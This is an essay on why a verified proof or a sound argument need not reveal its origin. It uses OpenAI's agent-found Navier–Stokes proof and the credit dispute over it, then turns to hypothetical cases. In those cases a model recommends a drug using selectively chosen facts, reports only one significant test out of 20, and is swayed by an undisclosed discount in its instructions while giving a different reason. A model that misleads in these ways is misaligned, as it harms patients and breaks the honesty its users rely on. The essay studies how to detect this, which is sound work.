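On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

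People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. If it is, Lean's check establishes the theorem, even where the written proof differs from the Lean proof.

Readers can accept the proof without knowing how the agents found it. This matters because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. At 250 words a minute, with three words to every four tokens, one person would need about 740 years to read them all without a break.

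The check can't show where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By 22 August, they had a proof, verified in Lean, that these equations can also blow up under a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's.

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster called OpenAI's use of an outside force "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that approach. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and said he was not accusing anyone.

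OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also gives another explanation for the outside force, which is that it assigned separate groups of agents to versions of the problem with and without one.

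However, OpenAI added that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next day, in a stronger denial quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes the pair's breakthrough in mid-August, but not the earlier months of their project.

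Lean would have accepted the proof whether the agents had devised the method themselves, adapted it from published papers, or run on a model that had learned from the pair's drafts. Similarities between the two teams' proofs would not settle where the method came from either, since, according to Quanta Magazine, both relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists facts that would help more: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could have trained on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

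The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. By OpenAI's account, its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and used Codex to pass useful ideas from one group to another. Bubeck says that nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. That could be true even if Buckmaster is right, since people can direct a search without supplying the ideas.

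Buckmaster and Bubeck also give conflicting accounts of the private talks about credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author, while Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the authorship of his own work.

These questions matter whether or not the theorem is true. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort to finish the work first.

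A correct proof may also leave mathematicians with little new understanding. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians felt they had learned little from OpenAI's solution. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge as "the most horrendous I have ever read", even though Lean later verified their result. A faithful record of the agents' search would probably not help mathematicians understand much more. They would learn more from a reconstruction that presents the main ideas in a sensible order.

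### True premises, selectively chosen

If a proof is sound, its conclusion is true whatever facts the author left out. Recommendations usually rest on weaker arguments, which further facts can overturn.

Suppose a doctor asks a model which of two drugs to give a patient who is at risk of a stroke. Both drugs prevent blood clots, but both can cause serious bleeding. These invented figures are for 1,000 similar patients over a year:

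| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 20 | 25 |
| Serious bleeds | 30 | 10 |

The model writes that 20 patients in 1,000 have a stroke on drug A and 25 on drug B, so drug A leads to fewer strokes. It recommends drug A. The argument about strokes is sound, but the model could have argued just as soundly that drug B leads to fewer serious bleeds, and then recommended drug B. The doctor could check either argument, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know which drug to prescribe.

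Giving 1,000 patients drug A instead of drug B would prevent 5 strokes and cause 20 serious bleeds. If nothing else matters, drug A is better only if a stroke is more than four times as bad as a serious bleed. The model could make its recommendation follow logically by adding the premise that the drug with fewer strokes is the better choice. A doctor who had seen only the first row of the table might accept that premise without much thought, but one who had seen both rows might well reject it.

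With the whole table, the doctor can make the decision without knowing why the model chose drug A. A reader can sometimes make up for a selective argument by finding the missing facts. But a real decision may also depend on the patient's kidney function, other medicines, risk of falling and wishes, and no simple formula combines them. The doctor may then have to rely partly on the model to have considered every relevant factor and given each a reasonable weight, and a sound argument about strokes is no evidence that it did.

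Selection can also distort statistical evidence. Suppose a model tests whether any of 20 foods is linked to headaches, and none of them really is. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The model could then report only the test that found a link with cheese. Its description of that test might be accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 tests will take the result too seriously. Here the way the model found its hypothesis affects how strong the evidence is, so discovery and justification are harder to separate than in mathematics.

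### When a reader has to rely on the model

The doctor has so far taken the figures in the table as given. If they come from the model and the doctor can't look them up, it matters how the model got them. A stroke rate from a clinical trial would look the same as one the model made up to favour drug A, just as Claude's made-up cosine looked calculated. A reference to the trial would let the doctor check the figure directly.

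The doctor may also want to know whether something unstated influenced the recommendation. Suppose the clinic's instructions to the model mention a discount from the company that makes drug A. The model could recommend drug A because of the discount but write only about strokes. If the doctor asked whether the discount mattered, the model's answer might also be unfaithful.

A better test is to run the model many times with the discount in its instructions and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. If it recommended drug A in 90 of 100 runs with the discount and 60 of 100 without it, the discount would be influencing its recommendations, even if every argument it wrote was sound. Applicants' names similarly influenced decisions in Macar and colleagues' hiring study. The test would not show that the discount determined this patient's recommendation, since the model usually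 chose drug A even without the discount.

If drug A is better for this patient, the patient loses nothing from the model's bias, but the clinic still has a reason to care because it will use the model again. If the model chose drug A for the stated reason, the clinic can expect it to keep recommending whichever drug leads to fewer strokes. If the discount was the real reason, the recommendations may change when the clinic changes supplier, even though the medical facts are the same. Even if the argument about strokes is sound, the clinic can't use it to determine which of these to expect.

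### People's reasons

People also give good reasons that did not influence their decisions. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by using plausible theories about what causes such choices, rather than by observing their own thinking. Lindsey and colleagues suggested something similar about Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers.

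Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that Nisbett and Wilson had underestimated the shoppers, because position may have mattered only indirectly. If shoppers went from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they were comparing quality, and the order determined which pair they chose. Their explanations would then be incomplete rather than false, like a nudged model's reasoning.

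Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while doing a task than when they explain them afterwards. A model also writes its chain of thought before its final answer, but that doesn't guarantee that the chain shows how the model reached the answer.

It would be unreasonable to reject a model's sound argument just because its origin is unknown, since people accept sound arguments from one another without knowing how they were reached. But patients who must rely on a doctor's judgement have checks beyond the doctor's own account of what influenced it. They can get a second opinion, and medical journals ask authors to declare payments from drug companies. A doctor can sincerely give medical reasons for a choice without realising that a payment affected it. Nobody can make the doctor forget the payment and decide again, but a clinic that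 mentioned a discount in a model's instructions can delete it and rerun the same case.
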